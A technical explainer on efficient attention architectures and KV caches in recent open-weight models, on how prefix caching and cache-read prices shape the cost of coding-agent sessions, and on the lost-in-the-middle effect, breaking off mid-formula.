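Many open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026 don't use plain full attention in every layer. Some designs store fewer bytes per token, some let each token attend to fewer earlier tokens, and some replace the KV cache with a fixed-size state. The second and third kinds aren't subject to the lower bounds on exact attention because they compute something else, and they can lose information that full attention would keep.

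| Design | Attention work to read N tokens | Cache for N tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared heads or latent vectors | Proportional to N² | Grows with N, but more slowly |
| Sliding window of w tokens | Proportional to N × w | Stops growing at w tokens |
| Learned selection of k tokens | Proportional to N × k, plus a cheap scoring pass that is usually still N² | Grows with N |
| Fixed-size state | Proportional to N | Constant |

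### Smaller caches with full attention

In grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3 70B, groups of query heads share keys and values. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 32 query heads and only 2 key-value heads per layer, each 128 numbers wide. Each layer caches a key and a value for each of the 2 heads, or 512 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this takes 1,024 bytes, instead of the 16,384 that 32 separate key-value heads would need. The arithmetic hardly changes, because all 32 query heads still compare their queries with every earlier token. The saving is in memory and memory traffic, which usually limit decoding speed. The model can still attend to every earlier token, but each group of 16 query heads uses the same keys, which leaves the heads less room to specialize.

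DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention goes further by compressing each token into one short vector, called a latent, and caching only that. Learned matrices then recover every head's keys and values from the latent. Later tokens can still attend to the token, but anything about it that doesn't fit into the latent is lost.

Google's Gemma 4 uses the same numbers as both key and value in the global layers of its larger models. In Gemma 4 31B, each key and each value has 512 numbers. The model marks each token's position by altering a quarter of the key's numbers, so only those 128 have to be stored twice. The cache needs 640 numbers per head instead of 1,024, the 37.5 percent saving given in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Serving software has to be written to take advantage of this. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that a search of the code of vLLM, SGLang and several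 other programs in the autumn of 2026 found none that did. The modified version in that paper cut the global cache from 2.50 to 1.67 GiB at 32,768 tokens.

### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers in repeating groups of six: five with 1,024-token windows and one global layer, which attends to the full context. To process the 100,000th token of a prompt, each windowed layer compares it with about 1,000 tokens and the global layer compares it with all 100,000. Each group therefore makes about 105,000 comparisons per head for that token, instead of the 600,000 that six global layers would make.

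The 50 windowed layers need at most 0.84 GB of cache at two bytes per number, however long the context. The ten global layers need 81,920 bytes per token, or 21 GB at 262,144 tokens, before any saving from reused keys. If all 60 layers were global, the cache would need 129 GB at that length. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) measured the effect on a 2-billion-parameter model with 32,000 tokens of context. The cache added 60 percent to memory use when every layer was global, and less than 15 percent with three windowed layers for each global one.

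A windowed layer can't look up a fact 50,000 tokens back. Information can travel further than one window by passing from token to token through successive layers, but it arrives mixed with everything else those tokens carry. Exact lookup of distant text depends on the global layers.

The mix of layers doesn't determine long-context accuracy on its own. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both use five windowed layers for every global layer. On a 128,000-token version of MRCR, which asks a model to find one of eight similar items in a long conversation, Gemma 3 scored 13.5 percent and Gemma 4 scored 66.4 percent. The two models were trained differently, and Gemma 4 could reason before answering.

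### Learned sparse attention

A sliding window always keeps the newest tokens, whether or not they matter. DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses tokens by relevance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the procedure for each new token:

1. A small component called the indexer computes a short query for the new token and compares it with short keys for all earlier tokens.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
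3. The full attention heads attend to those tokens only.

At the 100,000th token, the main attention covers 2 percent of the context. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the model's existing attention pattern, then trained the whole model with selection switched on. The resulting model scored four points higher than its full-attention predecessor on AA-LCR, which includes about 100,000 tokens of documents with each question.

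The cache doesn't shrink, because any token may be selected later. The indexer's work is also still quadratic. Although it uses few heads and 8-bit arithmetic, it takes up a significant share of the attention budget in long contexts, according to *IndexCache* (2026). That paper's remedy is to let several layers reuse one layer's selection.

If the indexer wrongly passes over a token, that layer cannot attend to it for that query. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) gives an idea of how much poor selection can lower benchmark scores. When DeepSeek-V3.2 kept one indexer in eight, its scores on three long-context benchmarks changed by less than a point. With one in 32, its score on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, fell by 29.8 points. Additional training reduced that loss to 5.2 points.

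Alibaba's Qwen team reduced the indexer's computation in another way. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the indexer averages the keys of every four tokens and scores the resulting blocks, which cuts its comparisons to a quarter. At a million tokens, the model's attention ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. These timings cover only the attention code, so the whole model speeds up by less.

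*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shrinks the cache as well. Some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one and attend to a selection of the merged entries. Others merge much larger groups and attend to all of them. Both kinds also keep a small window of recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's compute per token and 10 percent of its cache. Merging can blur the differences between neighbouring tokens, which matters most for exact strings such as file paths and identifiers.

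### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention keeps no separate record of each token. Each head has a state, a table of numbers that links keys to values, and every token updates it. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen's recent models use, does this in five steps:

1. It multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1, so that old information fades.
2. It looks up the new token's key in the state to find the value already stored there.
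3. It subtracts that value from the new token's value to get the error.
4. It multiplies the error by a second number, β, also between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the state under the new key.
5. It looks up the token's query in the updated state to produce the output.

For a state S, key k and value v, the update is

S ← αS + βk(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and α and β are both 1. The state returns 8 for the key (1, 0). If a later token has the same key and the value 5, the state then returns 5 for that key, which is useful when a variable changes. But suppose the later token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 3. The lookup gives 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the error is −1.8. After the update, the new key correctly returns 3, but the old key returns 6.92 instead of 8 because the two keys overlap.

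Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by letting each row of the state fade at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to it raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, but update it differently. Zamba2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H combine these layers with attention layers.

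Most large models with such layers are hybrids that keep some full-attention layers. Qwen 3.6 27B has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, according to Belcak and colleagues. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the same ratio of Kimi Delta Attention layers to full-attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. An earlier experimental model, Kimi Linear, used up to 75 percent less memory than full attention and produced output up to 6 times as fast at a million tokens. A 75 percent saving is expected when only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache.

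### Why a fixed-size state must forget

A state with b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values. Once there are more possible histories than that, at least two must lead to the same state, and the state can't be used to tell them apart later. This argument is sound but matters little at current context lengths. The Gated DeltaNet matrices in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model take up 24 MiB, or about 200 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries at most 18 bits, so in principle the state has room for about 11 million tokens.

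A head whose keys have 128 numbers can store at most 128 arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. After that, new keys overlap with older ones, so each new pair disturbs the older pairs, as in the example above. A model has many heads and layers, and it doesn't need to recall everything exactly, but the limit is still far below what a bit count suggests.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tests this with facts hidden in only 2,000 tokens. On the easiest version, ordinary attention and Kimi Delta Attention both scored at least 99 percent. On the hardest, ordinary attention scored 89 to 99 percent across four settings, while Kimi Delta Attention scored 2 to 79 percent. The best modified version of Kimi Delta Attention scored 18 to 100 percent, so better training or design can recover part of the loss.

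### How much hybrids retain

A model doesn't need exact recall in every layer. Fixed-size states can track the gist, and a few full-attention layers can retrieve exact details. The Qwen team tested this idea with three versions of a 28-layer model that differed only in their attention. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 percent on nine benchmarks. Replacing full attention with 128-token windows in three quarters of the layers raised the average to 51.2 percent. Using Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state, in those layers instead raised it to 53.8 percent. These benchmarks have short inputs, so the results show that the states do not harm general ability, but they don't test whether a hybrid can recall distant text.

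The team tested the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks, which bears more directly on recall. Both versions below use Gated DeltaNet in three out of four layers.

| Test and input length | Full attention in the remaining layers | Sparse attention in the remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER, 512K to 1M | 90.1 | 93.0 |
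| MRCR, 128K | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Up to 256,000 tokens, the hybrid finds nearly everything, which is strong evidence for the reply. Its MRCR score collapses beyond that length, but the comparison has no version with full attention in every layer, so it can't show whether the Gated DeltaNet layers caused this. The reason may be that the training sequences were 256,000 tokens long. Letting the remaining layers attend to fewer tokens raised scores at the longest lengths and lowered them by about a point at the shorter ones.

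### Why a hybrid still costs more at length

In Nvidia's tests, output from the hybrid Qwen 3 Coder Next cost seven times as much at a 256K window as at 16K, probably because a quarter of its layers still keep a cache for every token. Removing the cache from the other layers lowers the cost at both lengths, so the ratio between them changes little.

The smaller Qwen3.5-4B has eight full-attention layers, which together need 32 KiB per token, and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, which together need a fixed 25.5 MiB per request. With 64 GiB of memory for caches, a server could hold about 120 requests of 16,384 tokens, but only about 8 of 262,144. If all 32 layers used full attention, it could hold 32 and 2. The hybrid fits about four times as many requests at either length, but the number still falls by a factor of about 15 from the shorter length to the longer. Qwen 3 Coder Next also activates only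 3 billion parameters per token, so the small, fixed amount of weight data it reads does little to mask the growth in cache reads.

In *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) measured the same effect in speed. Four simultaneous requests to Qwen3.5-4B produced 472 tokens per second over the first 16,000 tokens of output, but averaged 218 over 256,000. Without changing any weights, they then limited the full-attention layers during decoding to a window of recent tokens, the first 256 tokens, and the most relevant 32-token pages from the rest of the context. The software reselected these pages every 32 steps.

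With the fastest settings, speed stayed at about 483 tokens per second at every length, a 2.2-fold gain at 256,000 tokens. Gains were similar for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model but smaller for dense models such as Qwen3.5-27B, which spend more time reading weights. Some models ran slower at short lengths because choosing pages takes time. The method doesn't change prefill or shrink the cache, so it doesn't help a server hold more requests.

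With the best settings for each model, average accuracy on 21 long-context datasets stayed within half a point of the original's. Those datasets go up to only 64,000 tokens, but the twofold speedups appear at 256,000. In one longer trial, Qwen3.5-4B worked on speeding up four small programs in a conversation that reached 256,000 tokens. With a window and page budget of 4,096 tokens each, the modified model matched the original on two programs and did better on another. This is encouraging, but four programs are too few to show that accuracy holds at that length.

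### EdgeRock and a constant-size memory

*EdgeRock* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the growing cache. It starts from Qwen3.5-4B, keeps the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, and gives the eight full-attention layers a 1,024-token window and a bank of "anchors", which are stored keys and values that later tokens can attend to directly. As the model reads, a small network scores each token by how useful it is likely to be later. Every 256 tokens, the software compares the new candidates with the anchors in the bank and keeps the best 1,024 for each of four groups of heads.

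EdgeRock's attention cache takes up 72 MiB at any length, while the original model's takes up 8 GiB at 262,144 tokens. In tests on one 80 GB GPU with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output, EdgeRock averaged 4.9 times as much output per second, mainly because it could process many more requests at once.

EdgeRock lost little accuracy in mathematics. It scored 82.9 percent on the 2024 to 2026 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition, compared with 86.1 percent for the original model. None of the 16 other models with fixed-size memory scored above 18.8 percent, although they also differed in their training. EdgeRock lost more accuracy in science and programming, falling from 77.3 to 64.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 75.7 to 61.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

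Ji and colleagues also asked EdgeRock 1,024 questions about details in contexts of 16,000 to 130,000 tokens. It answered 94.1 percent correctly. It did worst on variable binding, one of the four tasks, where it answered all four questions correctly in only 34 of 64 contexts. With the anchors switched off, it answered 0.4 percent of the 1,024 questions correctly, so the Gated DeltaNet states and the windows, which were still active, carried almost none of the distant details in this model. A model trained without anchors might have learned to store more in its states.

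At 130,000 tokens, each group of heads in EdgeRock keeps fewer than 1 percent of the tokens as anchors, and the model has to choose them as it reads, before later steps show which tokens are needed. Sparse attention can go back to a token it skipped earlier, but EdgeRock can't recover an anchor it has discarded. An agent could therefore lose a line from an early file that seems unimportant until a test fails fifty steps later.

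## How an agent's bill grows with its steps

An agent sends its whole history again at every step, and the customer pays for every token sent, so the bill for a session grows quadratically with the number of steps. With a flat price per token, a prompt that is twice as long costs exactly twice as much, whatever compute the provider uses. A cheaper attention design lowers the provider's cost per step, but the customer's bill would grow quadratically even if attention took linear time.

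### The triangular sum

Suppose that each step adds *a* tokens to the history, including tool results and the model's own output. The model receives *a* tokens at step 1, 2*a* at step 2, and so on. Over S steps, the total input is

a + 2a + 3a + … + Sa = aS(S + 1)/2

After 20 steps that each add 10,000 tokens, the session contains 200,000 distinct tokens, but the customer has paid for 10,000 × 20 × 21 ÷ 2 = 2.1 million input tokens. Another 20 steps would double the distinct text to 400,000 tokens and raise the total input to 8.2 million, or 3.9 times as much.

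If the distinct text amounts to N = aS tokens, the total input is N(S + 1)/2. For a given N, the total is therefore almost proportional to the number of steps. Adding 200,000 tokens in 10 steps of 20,000 produces 1.1 million tokens of input, while adding them in 200 steps of 1,000 produces 20.1 million. Opening five files in one step therefore costs less than opening them one at a time. In the developers' logs, the agents made an average of only 1.2 tool calls per step, and Zhu and colleagues recommend combining more calls in each step.

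Text that enters early also costs more than text that enters late. In a 100-step session, the customer pays 100 times for a token that arrives at step 1 and once for a token that arrives at the last step.

### What prefix caching changes

With prefix caching, the customer pays the full input price for new tokens and a fraction of it, the cache-read price c, each time a later step reuses them. Over S steps there are aS fresh tokens and aS(S − 1)/2 cache reads. Measured in fresh tokens, the input costs

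aS + c × aS(S − 1)/2

The 20-step session processes 200,000 fresh tokens and reads 1.9 million tokens from the cache. Its input costs as much as 390,000 fresh tokens at c = 0.1 and 247,500 at c = 0.025. The table continues the example with the same 10,000 tokens per step.

| Steps | Distinct tokens | Cost without caching | Cost at c = 0.1 | Cost at c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 2,100,000 | 390,000 | 247,500 |
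| 40 | 400,000 | 8,200,000 | 1,180,000 | 595,000 |
| 80 | 800,000 | 32,400,000 | 3,960,000 | 1,590,000 |

Cache reads cost as much as fresh input when c(S − 1)/2 = 1, or S = 1 + 2/c steps. That is 21 steps at c = 0.1 and 81 steps at c = 0.025, whatever the size of the steps. In longer sessions, the quadratic cache-read term is larger than the fresh-input term. Caching multiplies the quadratic term by c but doesn't remove it, so going from 40 to 80 steps still raises the cost 3.4-fold at c = 0.1 and 2.7-fold at c = 0.025.

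Anthropic and OpenAI also charge more for tokens written to the cache than for plain input, usually 1.25 times as much. This raises the cost of the 20-step session to the price of 440,000 or 297,500 fresh tokens and moves the crossover to 26 or 101 steps.

### Cache-read prices in 2026

In October 2025, cache reads on every Claude model cost a tenth of the input price, according to Anthropic. That was still the usual rate at the two largest American providers in the summer of 2026. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same input price as its predecessor and cache reads 75 percent cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Four weeks later, OpenAI halved its cache-read rate on its mid-priced model. The table shows prices per million tokens, based on the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM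 prices by up to 80%* (2026) and the providers' price pages.

| Model | Released | Fresh input | Cache read | c | Steps until cache reads cost as much as fresh input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.0028 | 0.02 | 101 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $1.00 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5 | $0.50 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $0.25 | 0.025 | 81 |
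| GPT-6 Sol | September | $2 | $0.20 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4 | $0.20 | 0.05 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2 | $0.10 | 0.05 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $0.20 | 0.025 | 81 |

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also have a rate of 0.05, according to OpenAI, while most of the company's other recent models remain at 0.1.

Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. When a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual rate for input and cache reads and 1.5 times the usual rate for output, across the whole request. It lists the same multipliers for GPT-6.1 Sol and the small GPT-6 Luna. Google has a similar surcharge for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic dropped such surcharges for most of its models, and its *Pricing* states that a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per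 token as one of 9,000. Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, is an exception, with every rate five times as high for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

Once an agent's context passes the threshold, a surcharge applies to every later step. An agent that starts with 8,000 tokens and adds 1,750 per step, roughly the pace in the developers' logs, passes 100,000 tokens after 53 steps and 272,000 after about 150. On GPT-6 Astra, the cost of cache reads for a single step then rises from $0.27 to $0.54.

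At the same pace, a session on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost the following, assuming the cache never expires and the model writes 500 tokens per step, which is close to the average in the logs.

| Steps | Final context | Cache writes | Cache reads | Output | Total | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 181,250 | $1.81 | $1.86 | $2.00 | $5.67 | $78 |
| 200 | 356,250 | $3.56 | $7.21 | $4.00 | $14.78 | $295 |
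| 400 | 706,250 | $7.06 | $28.43 | $8.00 | $43.49 | $1,151 |

Cache writes and output grow in proportion to the number of steps. Cache reads roughly quadruple each time the number of steps doubles, so they rise from a third of the bill at 100 steps to two thirds at 400.

### What developers' sessions cost

Zhu and colleagues collected logs of 4,265 sessions run between September 2025 and June 2026, 2,676 in Claude Code and 1,589 in Codex. At June 2026 list prices, the sessions would have cost about $40,400 in total. The average session cost $9.70 and the median $0.61, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more.

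The 99th percentile was 74 times the median for tool-driven steps per session and 292 times the median for cost. If the most expensive sessions were also the longest, cost grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 1.3. This fits the theory, at least as a rough check, since the exponent should fall between 1 and 2 when output and fresh input grow linearly and compaction periodically resets the longest histories.

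The cache served 95.7 percent of all input tokens. Cache reads still accounted for 59.5 percent of the cost, fresh input (including the surcharge for cache writes) for 29.2 percent, and output for 11.2 percent. The median step had 119,000 cached tokens, and at the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive tier in the logs, cache reads make up about 85 percent of its cost. The share across all steps is lower because a small number of steps missed the cache and were billed at full price for long histories.

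All the main models in the logs had a cache-read price of 0.1. The next table shows the shares at lower cache-read prices, with everything else unchanged.

| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 59.5% | 42% | 27% |
| Fresh input and cache writes | 29.2% | 42% | 53% |
| Output | 11.2% | 16% | 20% |
| Total bill, relative to c = 0.1 | 100 | 70 | 55 |

At Fable 5.2's rate, cache reads are no longer the largest item. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.025 lowers this bill by 45 percent, much less than the 70 to 75 percent that Woolf estimates. Woolf assumes that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of spending on coding agents. In these logs they make up about 96 percent of input tokens but a smaller share of spending, because fresh input and output cost far more per token.

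### What breaks the cache

A change to the prompt makes the cache unusable from that point on, so the order of the prompt's parts matters. Anthropic's cache covers the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages, so editing one tool's description makes the provider process the entire prompt again. Switching web search on or off changes the system prompt, which invalidates the cache for the system prompt and all the messages. A developer who puts the current time at the top of the prompt will never get a cache read. OpenAI has similar rules and recommends in its guide that developers put stable text first.

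Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a history of 100,000 tokens and its software changes something 30,000 tokens in. The provider then writes the other 70,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs $0.70 instead of the $0.014 it would have cost to read them. Software that shortens the history to save money adds this cost with each edit.

Pauses also cause cache misses, because providers delete entries that go unused for a while. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, and doesn't charge extra to renew it. Extending the lifetime to one hour raises the write price from 1.25 times to twice the input price per token. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its recent models, or 12 hours for a write price of 2.5 times the input price.

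In the logs, the cache hit rate was 97.5 percent for steps that followed a tool result and 84.4 percent for steps that followed a message from the user. Tools usually finish quickly, while people can take much longer to reply. Misses started to appear after pauses of about five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. Only 19 percent of the tokens that providers processed as fresh input were new to the session. The rest were mostly histories that had dropped out of the cache, along with some of the models' own outputs, which Claude and GPT-5.5 mostly seem to process again at the next step instead of saving the keys and values from decode.

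Zhu and colleagues estimate that preventing all the misses caused by users' pauses would have cut the total bill by at most 12.8 percent. When cache reads are cheaper, a miss costs more relative to a hit. On a model with c = 0.1, writing a token to Anthropic's cache again costs 12.5 times as much as reading it, but on Fable 5.2 it costs 50 times as much. Resuming a session with 119,000 tokens of context after a long break costs $1.19 on that model, compared with $0.024 if the cache is still there.

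The average price of an input token, as a multiple of the fresh price, is hc + 1.25(1 − h), where h is the hit rate and c is the price of a cached token on the same scale. If the hit rate falls from 95.7 to 90 percent, the input bill rises by 44 percent at c = 0.1 and by 90 percent at c = 0.025. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, found a comparable effect by replaying a public collection of recorded coding runs from Nvidia. The runs would cost $1.07 million with a perfect cache and $1.97 million at the 89 percent hit rate reported for Claude Code. Others have measured 95 percent for Claude Code, which is closer to the figure in the developers' logs.

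An agent's software can keep a cache alive by sending a tiny request every few minutes, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. On Fable 5.2, 50 of these reads cost as much as one rewrite, so this saves money for pauses of up to about four hours. At c = 0.1, it saves money for pauses of only up to about an hour. Buying the one-hour cache lifetime is simpler. For a history of 119,000 tokens, it adds $0.71 to the cost of the writes, but it saves more than that if the agent pauses even once for between five minutes and an hour.

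### What a task costs

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task when models use very different numbers of tokens. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark grades a model's code changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the average cost per task from Anthropic's own tests. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 at the "high" effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons and works before it stops. At the maximum setting it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the next setting down. Fresh input and output cost half as much with Claude Opus 5.5, but it cost $12.82 per task at maximum effort for nearly the same score as Fable 5.2 at high effort.

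*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports agents' steps as well as their cost. In each of its 72 tasks, an agent programs a rule in a video game, such as which steps a character can climb. The table converts the paper's totals to dollars per task.

| Model | Agent software | Steps per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.5 | $6.16 | 53% |
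| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | Claude Code | 50.4 | $0.27 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code | 37.2 | $1.17 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 12.7 | $1.02 | 35% |

Opus 5 and DeepSeek's model took almost the same number of steps, so most of the 23-fold difference in cost must come from prices and the amount of text per step. GPT-5.6 Sol took a third as many steps in Codex as in Claude Code but cost only 13 percent less. If the same text had arrived in fewer steps, cache reads would have fallen by about two thirds. Codex often combines several commands into one call, so each step may have added more text. The cost of output also doesn't depend on the number of steps. Che and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences in the solve rate mean little.

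### Energy per session

Energy estimates for agents depend heavily on how they treat cached tokens. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work in Claude Code, which comprised 42 sessions and 993 million tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8 percent of those tokens. They compared their own energy model with EcoLogits, an existing tool that estimates energy mainly from output tokens and ignores input length. Their model adds the energy that the GPU uses to process fresh input and to read the stored keys and values for each output token.

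EcoLogits estimated about 10 kWh for the whole period, while the new energy model estimated about 250 kWh, or 6 kWh per session. Most of the gap comes from the cached context, since leaving it out lowers the new estimate to 37 kWh. For a typical request on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with about 153,000 cached tokens, 800 fresh tokens and 389 output tokens, the new energy model estimates 11.5 watt-hours. That estimate falls to 0.66 watt-hours if cache reads take no energy and rises to 30.1 watt-hours if the provider has to process the whole history again.

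The context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of the history came from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context would have cut energy use by about 60 percent.

The 250 kWh estimate is weak. Nobody has checked either method against a power meter for requests with long cached contexts. The new model matched measurements within 5 to 27 percent, but only for requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. The new model also assumes that the language model reads the full cache for every output token. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' architecture, and a language model with sparse attention would read much less. The argument that estimates based on output alone miss most of the work is stronger than any of the totals.

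### Whether cache reads cost providers anything

Diogo argues that rereading the history costs a provider almost nothing, although it is the largest item on many customers' bills. Prefill has already happened, so little computation remains. The GPU does read the whole cache from memory for every output token, but the provider already charges for that in the output price. During a tool call, the cache sits in memory and uses no compute or bandwidth. Diogo also points out that Anthropic doesn't count cache reads towards its input token limits, which exist to protect its capacity.

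This is nearly right for arithmetic. At the median step in the logs, the example model needs about 1 percent as much arithmetic to attend to the cached history as to process it from scratch.

Decode costs more. For Llama 3 70B, the keys and values for 119,000 tokens take up 39 GB. An H100 needs 11.6 milliseconds to read them once, and it reads them again for each output token, which adds up to 2.5 seconds for the median output of 214 tokens. At the $3.85 per hour used earlier, that comes to $0.0027, or about 2 cents per million cached tokens. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million on Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges 10 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison is rough because neither company publishes the size of its models' caches.

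The output price may not cover slower decode at long context lengths, since most providers charge the same per output token over a wide range of lengths. Cache reads are the main part of the bill that rises with context length, so the charge for them could partly pay for the slower decode. The charge is a crude way to do this, because at a given context length it is the same for a step that writes 40 tokens as for one that writes 4,000.

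The argument is weakest when the agent pauses, because the waiting cache takes up memory that other requests could use. The 39 GB in the example fill half of an H100, so keeping them there for a minute costs about 3 cents, more than Anthropic charges on Fable 5.2 to read that many tokens once. In the logs, tools took a median of only 0.1 seconds per step, but the average was 16.8 seconds, and users often took minutes to reply. Zhu and colleagues calculate that extending the cache's lifetime from five minutes to an hour would raise the hit rate from about 94 to 98.6 percent, but would require 2.7 times as much storage for idle caches.

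Google charges separately for reading from Gemini 3.1 Pro's cache, at $0.20 per million tokens, and for storing tokens there, at $4.50 per million tokens per hour. At those prices, storing a 119,000-token history for an hour costs $0.54 and reading it once costs $0.024. Anthropic and OpenAI have no separate storage charge, so their prices for writing and reading have to cover the cost of storage.

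The price cuts suggest that the old cache-read rate of a tenth of the input price was well above cost, at least for agents that send their next request within seconds. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has an even lower rate of 2 percent, though its attention design makes its cache much smaller. Competition may explain part of the fall, since Anthropic and OpenAI made several of their cuts within days of each other. A provider's cost for a cache read probably depends more on how long the cache has been idle and how much the model writes next than on how many tokens the cache holds.

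## How position in the input affects accuracy

At every step, an agent's operator pays for the model to process the whole history again, but the model doesn't use every part of it equally well. Many models answer best when the relevant information is near the start or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, a pattern called the lost-in-the-middle effect. Researchers call the advantage of the start the primacy effect and the advantage of the end the recency effect, terms from psychology, where they describe the same pattern in how people recall lists.

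A test of how position affects accuracy has to keep the input length fixed. It might place the same 20 documents before the same question and move only the document with the answer, from first place to tenth to last. If the tester adds documents instead, any loss of accuracy may come from the greater length, which is a separate effect called context rot.

### The original experiments

The effect gets its name from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's main task, models answered 2,655 real Google queries using Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each. Exactly one passage in each input contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search system had ranked as the most relevant passages without the answer. Each input had 10, 20 or 30 passages, which came to about 1,500, 2,900 or 4,400 tokens for GPT-3.5.

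In one of the two baselines, the models got no passages and had to rely on what they had learned in training. In the other, they got only the passage with the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages.

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
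| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage with the answer moved from first place to tenth, which left it slightly less accurate than with no passages. This is the paper's best-known result, but the other three models were much more accurate with passages than without them, wherever the answer was. The gap between the best and worst positions was 16 points for LongChat and about 4 for MPT and Claude. All four models lost far more than 4 points when given 20 passages instead of only the one with the answer.

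The second task did not require language understanding. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position. Putting the requested identifier both before and after the list raised GPT-3.5 to 100 percent. A token can only attend to earlier tokens, so a model that gets the question last has to process the whole list before it reaches the question. Repeating the question hardly changed the results on the Wikipedia passages, however.

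Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations for the curve. The distractors originally ran from most to least relevant, as search results do, but the curve remained when the researchers shuffled them and told the models so. It also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model then scored higher.

### Attention that favors the edges

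Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the cause in the attention weights. They gave Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 passages and measured how much attention each received when the model began its answer. The first and last passages received the most, even after the researchers shuffled the passages. But a passage in tenth place received noticeably more attention when it contained the answer than when it didn't. The model could therefore detect the right passage, but its bias toward the first and last passages was stronger.

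They treat the attention that a passage receives as a sum of two parts, one for its relevance and one for its position:

attention = relevance + position bias + noise

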